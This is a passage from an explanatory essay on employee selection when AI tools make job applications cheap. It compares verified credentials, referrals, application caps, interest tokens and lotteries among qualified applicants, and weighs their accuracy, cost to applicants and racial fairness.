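### Credentials and referrals

Verified credentials are hard to fake if the employer checks with the issuer. Honest applicants bear most of the expense because they have to pay for the course and the exam. Verification also removes only invented experience, and even real experience was a poor predictor of job performance to begin with. A payroll certificate with a proper exam is more like a job knowledge test, which predicts performance much better. The exam has to be supervised, or the certificate will be worth no more than a take-home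 test.

Referrals work differently because somebody else vouches for the applicant. An employee who recommends a bad hire will have to work with that person and may lose credibility with the boss. Even if a chatbot writes the recommendation, the employee's reputation still backs it. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 19% of applications already came through referrals. If companies start paying large bonuses for referrals, employees will have a reason to recommend people they hardly know, and referrals will become another proxy that people game.

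Referrals are also the method that most obviously shuts people out. Suppose 1,000 equally able people apply for 100 interviews, and 100 of them know someone at the company. If half of the interviews go to referrals, an applicant with a contact has a 50% chance of getting an interview, while everyone else has less than a 6% chance.

### Fewer applications

All of these methods would be easier to use if employers had fewer applicants to assess. If 10,000 people each apply to 50 of 500 similar jobs, every employer gets 1,000 applications. If each person could send only five, every employer would get 100 and could consider each one carefully. The same number of people would get jobs, and applicants would have to think about where they had a real chance. *Better Together* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted recruitment, cites a 2021 experimental study by Horton and Vasserman that makes a related case,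 *Job-seekers send too many applications*.

A single employer can't impose this rule, because it doesn't know how many applications Dana has sent elsewhere. It can only stop accepting applications after the first 100, which favors applicants with the fastest bots. A job board could limit how many applications each person sends if it checked identities so that nobody could open ten accounts, but applicants could still go to another board.

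A cap also hurts people whom screeners keep misjudging. In the pymetrics data, 4% of people who applied ten times got only negative recommendations. A limit of ten applications would have left them no further chances.

A gentler version lets people apply as widely as they like but gives them, say, three tokens to mark the jobs they want most. A chatbot can write an applicant a thousand enthusiastic letters, but it can't produce a fourth token. A token used on one job can't be used on another, and Dana gives up less by using hers on payroll jobs than a graphic designer would. Employers can therefore learn about interest and fit from tokens, but little about who is better among people who all want the same job. A famous company that gets tokens from everyone will learn almost nothing from them.

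### Drawing lots

If a score is no longer much help in comparing applicants above some minimum, an employer can choose among them at random. This differs from adding noise to the score, because the employer first rules out everyone below the minimum.

Suppose 1,000 applicants pass a supervised payroll test. The employer has time to interview 100 and will hire ten, using the same structured interview as before. It could interview the 100 with the best résumé scores or choose 100 at random. The table shows the average performance of the ten people hired, in standard deviations above the average for everyone who passed the test.

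| Correlation of résumé score with performance among those who passed | Interview the top 100 scores | Interview 100 at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 0.30 | 1.21 | 0.74 |

When the score is heavily gamed, as in the first row, the lottery loses about a tenth of the benefit of selection. In return, applicants who pass the test gain nothing from polishing their résumés, because each has the same one-in-ten chance of an interview. In the last row, the score is still useful, and the lottery would lose nearly 40% of the benefit. An employer needs some idea of which row fits its situation before it replaces its ranking with a lottery.

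The lottery can also help the employer check how well résumé scores predict interview performance. If the employer records the scores but doesn't use them to choose whom to interview, it can later compare them with interview results without the distortion of having picked only high scorers. With a hundred interviews, the estimated correlation would have a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the employer would need several rounds to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from one of 0.15.

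In a lottery, applicants' main incentive to cheat is to meet the minimum requirement. If that is a résumé score of 80, everyone will use a chatbot to reach 80, all 10,000 applicants may enter the draw, and Dana's chance drops to one in a hundred. The requirement therefore has to be hard to fake. Duplicate applications are another problem, because each one gives the applicant an extra chance of being drawn. In the Philippine experiment, 8% of applicants had applied more than once.

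Managers may still hate the idea because it's hard to tell a rejected applicant that her name wasn't drawn, though that explanation would at least be true.

### Who can afford better evidence

The most serious objection to abandoning the résumé is that sending one took almost no time or money. In-person interviews favour people who live nearby or can pay for the train, referrals favour people with useful connections, and take-home tests favour people with free evenings. If Anthropic's first 1,000 candidates each spent four hours on its take-home test, they did 4,000 hours of work in total, nearly all of it by people who didn't get the job.

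Employers can partly address this by paying for travel and trials, and by asking for them only once a candidate has a realistic chance. Asking Dana for two hours is fair if one in three people at that stage gets the job, but not if one in 300 does.

The old system wasn't neutral either. Years of experience has a validity of 0.07 and a Black–White gap of about half a standard deviation, so selecting on it shuts out many Black applicants while barely predicting job performance. Structured interviews have six times the validity and less than half the gap. Work samples also have good validity, but their gap is 0.67 standard deviations. Some of these gaps were measured in groups other than job applicants, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but an employer that switched from counting years to structured interviews would probably select both more accurately and more fairly.

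People looking for their first job have the least to gain from most of these changes. They have no work record to verify, few contacts to refer them, and often no job-specific skill to demonstrate. An employer can still give them a structured interview with questions that don't assume experience, though Sackett and colleagues couldn't tell whether such interviews work as well for beginners. The employer can also use a supervised cognitive test, but that has the largest Black–White gap in the table and, in studies from this century, a validity of only about 0.23.
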